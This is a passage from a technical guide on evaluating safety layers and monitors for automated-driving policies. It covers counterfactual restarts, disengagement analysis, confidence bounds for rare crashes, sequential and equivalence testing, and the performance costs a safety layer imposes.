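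*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor trained to predict safety violations from the values that a learned policy assigns to its available actions. At each step, the monitor estimates the probability that the episode will become unsafe. It didn't interfere, so the researchers could compare its predictions with what happened. On three standard test problems, it predicted violations accurately about halfway through the episode, with few false alarms.

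However, a safety layer that predicts a crash may still fail to prevent it. In the example above, the backup action might have come too late in 10 of the 57 flagged crashes, and braking might have caused new crashes in some of the 93 safe episodes, but we could not learn either from logging alone.

The total number of flags in an unshielded run is a poor predictor of the number of overrides in a shielded run. After the first flag, the unshielded car continues into states that the shielded car might never have reached, and the layer may flag every step until the crash. Only the first flag in an episode is sure to match an override in the shielded run.

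Some flags may have nothing to do with the later crash. If the layer flags a cut-in at step 5 and the car hits a different vehicle at step 35, the crash should not count as predicted. The evaluator should set a time window and check that the flag and the crash involve the same vehicle.

### Restarting the simulator at the override

The other method starts from a shielded run. At each override, the evaluator saves the complete state of the simulation, including the random sequences and any memory the policy keeps of earlier observations. They then reload that state, execute the blocked action and let the policy continue without the safety layer. If the policy avoids a crash, the override was probably unnecessary.

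When the traffic or the policy involves chance, one continuation isn't enough. The evaluator can run, say, 20 continuations with different random draws. If 5 of them crash, the policy had roughly a 25% chance of crashing from that point on. Sorting overrides by this figure shows which rules in the layer prevent likely crashes and which mostly interrupt safe driving.

The result depends on how long the layer stays off. If it comes back on at the next step, it will usually correct the mistake, so almost every override will look needless. Letting one of the 38 FASTER proposals through wouldn't have made the car hit the lorry, although letting them all through probably would have. The layer should therefore stay off at least until the conflict is over.

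An evaluator who uses separate restarts can also count the same crash twice. Suppose a drive has three override events, and the evaluator removes one at a time. Removing either of the first two leads to a collision, while removing the third only reduces the clearance. The first two were both necessary, and adding up the results of the restarts would give two averted crashes, but the car could have crashed only once, so together they averted at most one.

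Restarting can also give a layer credit for solving a problem it created. Suppose the layer brakes needlessly at step 10, and a lorry then closes in from behind. At step 14, the layer steers into the next lane to avoid it. Restarting from step 14 with the layer off ends in a crash, so the steering appears to have prevented one, but without the layer the car would not have slowed in front of the lorry. Only the first override in each episode occurs in a state that the unshielded policy would also have reached.

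The method also misses any crash that the layer didn't predict, because there is no override to restart from. Counting averted and caused crashes still requires complete matched runs.

A safeguard can apply the same idea while the car is driving. Cao and colleagues built one that simulates the driving policy about nine seconds ahead and intervenes only if another action looks clearly safer. This should reduce needless interventions, but it has to guess what other drivers will do. A restarted simulation can avoid that guesswork.

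### Human takeovers on public roads

In road tests of automated cars, a trained driver usually sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car seems about to make a mistake. The driver acts as a human safety layer, and evaluators need to find out what each takeover, or disengagement, prevented, just as they do for an override.

Waymo tried to find out what its drivers' interventions had prevented by simulating what would have happened without them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained driver in the car. For each disengagement, Waymo started the same version of its software from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver intervened, and simulated the next few seconds. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another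 road user. If it did, Waymo replaced that path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, since a following driver, for example, might have slowed down if the car had.

The simulations showed contact after 29 disengagements. The driver had prevented any contact in 27 of these, and in the other two the actual contact was milder than the simulated one. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If these figures cover the same driving, there were over 29,000 disengagements, so treating each one as an averted crash would have overstated the drivers' contribution more than a thousandfold. However, Waymo counted every switch out of automated driving, and only a tiny fraction were related to safety.

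Some of the takeovers clearly mattered. Of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag, three happened on the road and five occurred only in the simulations.

These results depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In one simulated head-on collision, the Waymo car stopped and a car driving the wrong way hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, but a swerve might have avoided the contact. The first check can also miss contacts. If another driver slowed because of the takeover, the recording includes that slowing, and the simulated car may pass safely when the real car would have crashed without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive.

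California no longer requires companies testing automated cars to report driver takeovers, or disengagements, which they had to do every year from 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published figures for more than 9 million test miles in February 2026 and warned in the announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars drive equally well.

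New California rules ended the requirement to file disengagement reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reports, which included precautionary and routine takeovers, did not provide meaningful safety insights.

Companies must instead file monthly reports of takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The rules took effect on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026), and this requirement applies from August 26, 120 days later. A company must report such a takeover even if its own simulation predicts that no crash would have happened. But the new definition may exclude takeovers in which a system that is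 working normally misjudges a gap, even though such mistakes matter when judging a driving policy.

Companies must also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph. An event counts if the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed. This threshold doesn't depend on a driver's judgement of danger, so it should allow fairer comparisons than disengagements did. But it applies only in automated mode, so a test driver who takes over before the car brakes can keep an event out of the count.

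## How much a small number of episodes can establish

In the intersection test by Park and colleagues, the filter had no collisions in 100 cases with five vehicles. A filter that failed in 1% of such cases would still have a 37% chance of producing that record. Every crash count is compatible with a range of true crash rates, and in a small evaluation the range is wide.

### No crashes in n episodes

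Suppose every episode has the same crash probability p and the episodes are independent. The chance of finishing n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a policy completes n independent episodes without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate per episode is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above this bound, a crash-free evaluation would happen less than one time in 20. The bound follows from the probability of no crashes in n episodes, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a crash rate of p. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is close to 0.05, so np is roughly 3 at the bound.

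| Episodes without a crash | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

Ten clean episodes can't rule out a car that crashes on every fourth drive. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes.

The bound applies only to driving similar to the sample, so 300 crash-free episodes in light traffic do not limit the crash rate in dense traffic. When Borquez and Fisac lowered the tyre friction, their most cautious filter had no crashes in 60 laps, so the upper bound on its crash rate is 4.9% per lap. That figure is valid only if the laps are independent, which they may not be, since they covered only three tracks.

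### Exact intervals for small counts

If the car crashes at least once, the same reasoning also gives a lower limit on the true crash rate. Suppose it crashes in 3 of 50 episodes. If the true rate were 16.5%, three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 1.3%, three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. These two rates are the ends of the exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval.

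A common approximation to the 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for low counts, as these results for 100 episodes show.

| Crashes in 100 episodes | Approximate interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 3.5% to 15.2% |

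With no crashes in 100 episodes, the approximate interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the crash rate is exactly zero. With one or three crashes, it includes negative crash rates and leaves out high rates that fit the data. The exact upper limit after no crashes is 3.6% here instead of 2.95% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the earlier bound allows 5% at one end.

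A mean with a standard deviation is even more misleading near zero. Suppose policies from five training seeds have crash rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 5%. A paper might report this as 1.0% ± 2.2%, a range that starts below zero and excludes the only policy that crashed. The standard deviation describes how much the policies differ and doesn't shrink as more of them are tested, so it can't show how precisely the evaluator knows the mean. Listing the five rates would be clearer.

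Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for a collision rate without the number of episodes. A rate of 0.0051, like the one Tomashevskiy reported, could come from 1 crash in 196 episodes, with an exact interval from 0.01% to 2.8%, or from 51 crashes in 10,000, with an interval from 0.38% to 0.67%.

### Planning the number of episodes

The evaluator should choose the number of episodes before the first run, based on the smallest improvement worth detecting. The power of a test is the chance that it finds a difference of that size if one exists, and 80% is a common target. For two arms with unrelated episodes, crash rates p₁ and p₂ and a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

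n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes, where the 7.85 comes from the 5% level and the 80% power.

Telling a crash rate of 8% from one of 4% takes about 550 episodes per arm. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, and telling 0.8% from 0.4% takes about 5,850. In all three cases the unshielded policy crashes roughly 45 times, which is how many crashes the evaluation needs to detect a halving of the crash rate.

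Matched pairs need fewer episodes. If a and c are the expected shares of pairs with an averted and a caused crash, the number of pairs is about

n = [1.96√(a + c) + 0.84√(a + c − (a − c)²)]² / (a − c)².

All three layers below cut the crash rate from 8% to 4%, but the ones that cause some crashes while preventing others are harder to tell from a layer that doesn't change the crash rate.

| Averted | Caused | Pairs needed |
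|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | about 195 |
| 5% | 1% | about 290 |
| 6% | 2% | about 390 |

An exact test may need somewhat more, and a small pilot run helps the evaluator guess a and c.

A safety layer's effect is easiest to detect when the layer averts every crash and causes none. At a baseline crash rate of 8%, 100 pairs contain eight crashes on average, and there is an 82% chance of at least six, the minimum for a significant result in McNemar's exact test. At a baseline rate of 1%, a similar chance requires about 790 pairs.

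A layer that passes that test could still fail often or cause crashes. Suppose it averts all eight crashes in 100 pairs and causes none in the other 92. By the zero-crash formula, it could fail in up to 31% of the drives that would otherwise crash and cause a crash in up to 3.2% of the drives that would otherwise be safe. In an earlier example, causing crashes in 0.2% of safe drives was enough to make a layer harmful on a good policy. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 1,500 otherwise safe drives in which the layer causes no crashes. Showing that the layer averts at least 95% of crashes takes 59 crashes, all averted, or about 740 episodes at an 8% baseline crash rate.

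### Episodes that share a scenario

These figures assume independent episodes. Suppose the evaluator instead runs 10 episodes on each of 20 scenarios, changing only the random draws. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same scenario, and m is the number of episodes per scenario, the effective number of episodes is

total episodes / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 episodes carry as much information as 200/3.7, or about 54, independent ones. If none of them ends in a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is about 5.4% instead of 1.5%. More repeats hardly help, because even unlimited episodes on the same 20 scenarios would be equivalent to only 20/0.3, or about 67, independent ones. Running 200 different scenarios once each would give 200 independent episodes.

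To get an interval for the difference between the arms, the evaluator can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole scenarios. The evaluator draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps every run from both arms for each scenario drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the difference in crash rates, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. This method fails when there are no crashes, because resampling crash-free runs can never produce one. In that case, a cautious evaluator would count each scenario as a single episode, which gives the bound for 20 episodes, 13.9%.

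### Training seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies. So when an evaluator claims that a safety layer works on policies trained in a certain way, each trained policy counts as one observation, however many episodes it drives. Episodes with a single trained policy are enough if the claim is only about that policy.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, measured how large this noise can be in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They studied a bonus reward given during training by a model that scores images of the scene, which is not a safety layer. Their main outcome was a "catastrophe", an episode whose accumulated safety cost exceeded 100, rather than a crash.

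One configuration was trained twice. The second set of policies was supposed to test a calibration step, but that step wasn't applied in MetaDrive, so both sets had the same settings. Their catastrophe rates still differed by 7.5 percentage points in the easy setting, 6.8 in the medium one and 8.2 in the hard one. On the four seeds that both sets used in the hard setting, the difference was 11.5 points.

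This is about as large as the study's main result. In the hard setting, the bonus reward lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% over ten seeds per method, a drop of 12.2 points (interval 3.2 to 21.8). The second set of policies had a rate of 27.6%, so using that set would have shown a drop of only 4 points. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

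Testing more policies would reduce the uncertainty in the mean baseline catastrophe rate more than running more episodes per policy. The ten baseline policies in the hard setting had catastrophe rates from 14% to 60%, each over 50 episodes, which gives their mean a standard error of about 4.1 points. Unlimited episodes with the same ten policies would lower the standard error only to about 3.5 points, while ten more policies with 50 episodes each would lower it to about 2.9.

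With very few seeds, a permutation test may also be unable to reach significance, however large the difference between methods. With three policies per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if all three policies from one method beat all three from the other, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With four policies per method, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

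In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight learning algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks and calculated how the 95% interval for the final score changed as they added seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that scores vary little between seeds. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for most of their experiments. None of the tasks involves driving, so the percentages may not apply to driving policies.

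The noise also depends on the test. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) tested driving agents in two CARLA towns not seen in training and calculated intervals across five training seeds. Their method's success rate was 36.6% in one town (interval 30.5% to 42.7%) and 85.6% in the other (84.0% to 87.2%).

A matched test of a safety layer removes some of this noise, because each policy serves as its own baseline. The evaluator can calculate the reduction in crash rate for each seed and compare the reductions. If the evaluator considers only whether each policy improved, a two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds, and with exactly six, every policy must improve.

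### Stopping when the results look good

The p-value of a fixed-sample test is valid only if the evaluator chose the sample size without looking at the results. Suppose a layer has no effect, and the evaluator recalculates McNemar's exact p-value after every pair with differing outcomes and stops once it falls below 0.05. Each recalculation is another chance of a false positive. Within the first 20 such pairs, the evaluator would wrongly find an effect 10.7% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a single test after all 20. Running 100 episodes, finding a p-value of 0.08 and adding 50 more is a milder form of the same mistake.

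Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that robotics researchers face this temptation constantly, since they often have only 10 to 60 trials and see the results one at a time. Their sequential test, STEP, lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each trial, a precomputed rule determines whether to declare one policy better or continue. The rule limits the total chance of a false positive over all possible stopping points. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests.

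A later method, N-SCORE, rests on a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it for comparing any two robot policies, but it also suits a safety layer. The evaluator starts with a total X of 1 and, after each matched pair, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores with and without the layer, and ξ is a number the evaluator chooses before seeing the pair. All three are between 0 and 1. The evaluator declares the layer better if X ever reaches 20. If the layer is no better than driving without it, X, which starts at 1, doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and stop at any point.

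Suppose a safe drive scores 1, a crash scores 0 and ξ is 0.5. An averted crash multiplies X by 1.5, a caused crash halves it, and all other pairs leave it unchanged. Eight averted crashes with none caused bring X to 25.6. A one-sided fixed-sample test would need only five, so being able to stop early requires more averted crashes. Setting ξ to 1 would also require only five, but a single caused crash would reduce X to zero permanently. N-SCORE adjusts ξ using the earlier results.

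The method also accepts graded scores, so a light collision could score higher than a severe one. On existing robot evaluations, it used up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-sample methods.

### Testing many scenarios or several layers

If an evaluator tests a useless layer separately on 20 kinds of scenario, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) when the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each kind of scenario would then need a p-value below 0.0025. If the layer causes no crashes, reaching that threshold takes at least ten averted crashes rather than six.

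Holm's method gives the same protection and is less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four layers have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two layers pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni. If the evaluator named one main comparison in advance, that comparison needs no correction.

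Picking the best of several layers causes a related problem. Suppose ten layers all have a true crash rate of 4%, and the evaluator tests each on its own set of 100 episodes. There is about a 60% chance that at least one layer records at most one crash, for an apparent crash rate of 1% or less. The evaluator should test the best-scoring layer again on new scenarios and report that result.

### Road mileage and rare crashes

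Serious crashes on public roads are so rare that the zero-crash bound requires enormous distances. The US has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the best-known version of this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They concluded that developers needed other methods besides test mileage, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recount in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025).

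That argument was about test fleets. Tesla's customers now drive with the supervised system at a rate of 9.48 billion miles a year, or 300 million miles about every 12 days. But a human supervises that driving, and more miles don't provide a matched baseline.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a simulator so that rare crashes occur sooner. Each crash is then weighted to correct for the change. If an event x has probability p(x) in normal traffic and q(x) in the simulation, each crash that follows it counts as p(x)/q(x) of a crash.

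Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes in half of them. The true rate is one crash per 20,000 encounters. If the simulator produces the cut-in in half of all encounters, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 simulated encounters there are about 250 crashes, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about five million encounters to produce 250 crashes.

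The estimate depends on p(x). If such cut-ins happen once in 5,000 encounters, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. Very unequal weights can also make the estimate unreliable. Crashes with weights w provide about as much information as (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted ones. If 100 crashes have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 101 crashes are equivalent to only about four.

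Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used this method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driverless cars. They simulated about 3,500 laps of a route through Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan, with other vehicles making dangerous manoeuvres more often than normal. After correcting for the higher frequency of these manoeuvres, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

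The researchers first checked the traffic model by simulating ordinary traffic without the extra danger. Its vehicles crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data, and the mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. This is a good check, but it covers only how human drivers behave around one another. The Autoware estimate also depends on how drivers behave around a car that sometimes stops in a roundabout for no visible reason. Several crashes happened when an aggressive driver entered a roundabout in front of Autoware, which had the right of way and didn't slow down in time. The estimated crash rate therefore depends on how many such drivers the model contains.

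With a gap of 1,000 times, even a large error in the traffic model wouldn't change the conclusion that Autoware was much less safe than a human driver. A much smaller error could overturn a finding that a layer halves the crash rate. Some errors cancel in the risk ratio because both arms use the same traffic, but an error in how often drivers follow too closely would not, since it mainly affects the layer that brakes.

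### Choosing scenarios or sampling traffic

Evaluators can choose scenarios instead of sampling traffic. Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 chosen scenarios, each with between 33 and 84 cases at different levels of difficulty. They ran every case three times and failed the software on a scenario if any run ended in a collision. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It handled all 40 cases of following another car but none of the 51 in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane.

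Such tests can make the cause of a failure easy to find. In one case at an intersection, Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid a turning car but never exceeded 3 m/s². The simulated laps exposed a different kind of fault, one that scenario writers would be unlikely to anticipate. After steering around a car entering a small roundabout, the software sometimes froze, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position.

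Zhao and colleagues show with a simple model that neither approach is always better at finding faults. Suppose the software has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of real driving situations. The chance that t randomly sampled situations all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵗ.

Now suppose the tester divides driving into n categories and runs t/n tests in each. If the fault lies entirely within a category that makes up a share s of real driving, the chance of missing it is

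(1 − q/s)^(t/n).

If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 driving situations, 1,000 randomly sampled tests miss it 37% of the time. Scenario testing splits the same 1,000 tests equally among 20 categories. If the fault occurs only in a category that makes up 1% of driving, scenario testing misses it 0.5% of the time, because that category gets 50 tests instead of the ten or so it would get from random sampling. If the category makes up half of driving, scenario testing misses the fault 90% of the time, because most of the tests go to other categories.

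Testing with chosen scenarios also has no obvious stopping point, and covering every category doesn't by itself give a crash rate. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure once every 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing many such faults may help less than fixing one that appears every few years.

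Scenario tests can still produce an overall crash rate if the evaluator weights each category's crash rate by that category's share of real driving. It makes sense to use chosen scenarios to find crashes that a safety layer causes or fails to prevent, and sampled traffic to estimate how much the layer lowers the crash rate.

The simulator's errors affect both approaches. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real failure rate into three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's own bias. More runs reduce only the sampling errors. In their invented example, the evaluator accepts a simulator after confirming with 95% confidence that its near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the rate on the road. A test of 50,000 simulated scenarios then gives a near-miss rate of 2.8%, with an interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval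 accounts only for sampling error in the simulation, and the 2-point difference allowed between simulator and road is about 14 times the interval's half-width.

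## Measuring what the layer costs in driving performance

Evaluators need to compare both crashes and driving performance with and without the safety layer, on the same matched episodes. A layer that replaced every action with full braking would do well on almost any measure of crashes, but the car would never reach its destination. The rule-based driver described earlier had a similar problem, since it rarely crashed but almost never reached its motorway exit.

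### What to report beside crashes

Six measures cover most of what a layer can cost:

- completion, the share of episodes in which the car reaches its goal in time;
- average speed, or travel time on a fixed route;
- hard braking, in events per kilometre above a stated threshold;
- jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, which passengers feel as lurching;
- time stationary, apart from stops that the traffic or the law requires;
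- computing time per step.

A layer can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose it makes the car alternate every second between speeding up and slowing down at 1 m/s². The average speed hardly changes and the car never brakes hard, but its acceleration changes by 2 m/s² every second, which passengers would soon notice.

Comfort measures also help in interpreting the crash count. According to *Comfort by Construction* (2026), policies trained in popular driving simulators often accelerate and jerk well beyond the levels of even aggressive human drivers. Their safety scores are therefore partly inflated by evasive manoeuvres too harsh for a comfortable ride. A safety layer with a violent backup action could inflate the score in the same way.

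The layer's computing time is easy to overlook because simulators can pause until it finishes. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) tested a filter for cars that share their positions and routes by radio and make a decision every 100 milliseconds. A single program calculating all the cars' actions together missed that deadline with 20 or more vehicles. When each car did its own calculation, 95% of steps took less than 14 milliseconds, even with 50 vehicles. A test with ten cars would not have shown this difference, so evaluators should time the layer in the densest traffic it will meet and report the slow steps as well as the average.

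### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three quantities that put safety and performance side by side. They wrote them for monitors that watch a perception system for errors, but the definitions also work for a safety layer. Each test situation gets a safety score S and a mission score M for everything that happens afterwards. Write S₀ and M₀ for the scores without the layer, S₁ and M₁ for the scores with it, and S* for the safety score of a system that makes no mistakes. Averaged over the test situations:

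- safety gain = S₁ − S₀, the hazard that the layer removes;
- residual hazard = S* − S₁, the hazard that remains;
- availability cost = M₀ − M₁, the performance that the layer takes away.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to S* − S₀, the hazard of the unprotected system. If a crash scores −1, a safe drive scores 0 and a faultless system never crashes, the safety gain is the share of drives in which the layer averts a crash minus the share in which it causes one. The residual hazard is the share of drives in which the layer causes a crash or fails to prevent one. The risk ratio is the residual hazard divided by the hazard of the unprotected system.

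Guerin and colleagues tried this in CARLA, with a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with camera faults such as smoke, glare and noise. Their monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, so the safety gain and the residual hazard were both 0.075. It also removed about 80% of the car's driving time, which gave an availability cost of 0.80.

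The experiment somewhat exaggerates the availability cost, since the car could not set off again after an emergency stop. The result also depends heavily on the scoring method. When Guerin and colleagues scored the same monitor frame by frame, on whether it caught the pedestrian detector's mistakes, the availability cost was only 0.065, because a false alarm affected a single frame rather than ending the journey as it did in the simulated drive.

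Evaluators also choose how to define the mission score. In this experiment it was 1 while the car was moving and 0 while it was stopped, so a layer that slowed the car to a crawl would not have lowered the score.

### Fewer collisions and more hesitation

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) published an early and unusually complete set of figures for a learned driving policy. At Woven Planet, a Toyota company, they trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based fallback layer. The layer rejects any planned path that breaks a traffic rule, comes too close to another road user or exceeds limits on acceleration and jerk, and substitutes the most similar path from a set of acceptable ones.

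They ran the planner with and without the layer in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next. The scenes were 25-second recordings of city traffic, but other road users could slow down to avoid the car.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Without the layer | With the layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Discomfort braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
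| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

With the safety layer, the car had 87 fewer collisions and 63 more passive events per 1,000 miles. A passive event means that the car was more than 5 m/s slower than the human driver in the recording and had fallen behind that driver's position. Vitelli and colleagues call the increase in passive events a necessary trade-off, and it looks like a good one. However, a car that drove 4 m/s too slowly throughout a scene would not have counted as passive, so the layer may have caused delays that are not included in these figures. Average speed or travel time would have shown them.

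The layer greatly reduced discomfort braking even though it can order emergency stops, probably in part because it rejects paths with too much jerk. The measure counts scenes in which jerk drops below −5 m/s³, so the layer partly enforces the measure used to judge it, as with substitute safety measures.

In more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco, the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the time. There was no comparison run over the same miles without the layer, so this figure doesn't show how much the layer worsened the driving or what it prevented.

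### When prevented crashes hide the cost

A layer can also make the car's performance look better. Xu and colleagues ran ten crash-prone policies at a simulated roundabout and intersection. Adding a safety filter eliminated collisions and raised the rate at which vehicles reached their exits from 0.87 to 1.20 per second, because cars that would have crashed completed their journeys. *CoSafe* (2026), which tests a safety layer on several learned driving systems, similarly reports route completion 16% higher on average with the layer.

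These gains are real, but they can hide losses in driving performance. Suppose the policy completes 900 of 1,000 drives without the layer and 930 with it.

| | Completed with the layer | Not completed with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without the layer | 850 | 50 |
| Not completed without the layer | 80 | 20 |

Completion rises by three points, but the layer also prevents the car from finishing 50 of the 900 drives that the policy would have completed alone. Like the crashes the layer causes, these lost drives matter more as the policy improves.

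The fairest comparison of speed and comfort uses only the 850 pairs in which both runs finish. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, compares jerk this way because failed runs can have different jerk. The evaluator should report the 50 lost drives alongside this comparison, since they may include the layer's worst effects.

Override counts are a poor measure of lost time. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the new filter and another one both prevented every collision. The other filter switched cars to full braking 65.7 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.3 times for the new one, but it let 1.18 vehicles per second reach their exits, almost the same rate as the new filter.

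Faster driving can make the ride less smooth and delay other cars. Xu and colleagues later replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at the roundabout with filtered policies. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, but the median jerk was about four times as high. The policies also entered in front of circulating cars when a human would have waited, and in one case a circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. An evaluation that timed only the entering car would have missed that delay. The comparison replaces the human driver as well as adding the filter, so it doesn't measure the effect of the filter alone.

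### "No significant loss" is not "no loss"

Evaluators often say that a layer caused no significant loss of performance. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, this can mean either that there is no loss that matters or that the test was too small or noisy to detect one. The example below compares a small and a large test with the same completion rates.

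| | 200 pairs | 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed only without the layer | 8 | 80 |
| Completed only with the layer | 4 | 40 |
| Change in completion | −2 points | −2 points |
| p-value, McNemar's exact test | 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| 90% interval for the change | −4.8 to +0.8 | −2.9 to −1.1 |

The small test finds no significant loss, but the completion rate could easily have fallen by four points.

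An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter. The evaluator first chooses a margin, say 3 percentage points. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests, one against a true change of −3 points or worse and one against a change of +3 points or more. If both reject at the 5% level, performance with and without the layer counts as equivalent. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −3 and +3 gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

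With a margin of 3 points, the test with 200 pairs is inconclusive. The test with 2,000 pairs shows both a statistically significant loss and equivalence, so the loss is real but small enough to accept.

Often only a loss matters, because nobody would object if the layer raised the completion rate. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test for this, which *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants. If the layer truly has no effect on completion, an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level requires about

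n = 6.18 × d / M²

pairs, where d is the share of pairs in which only one of the two runs completes and M is the margin. With d at 6%, as in the example, a margin of 3 points needs about 410 pairs and a margin of 1 point about 3,700.

The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results and explain the choice, since almost any layer passes if the margin is wide enough. A margin of 3 percentage points allows up to one extra failed trip in 33, which may be too many for a taxi service. The same margin would be far too wide for crashes, because a layer that raised the crash rate from 0.5% to 2% could count as equivalent.

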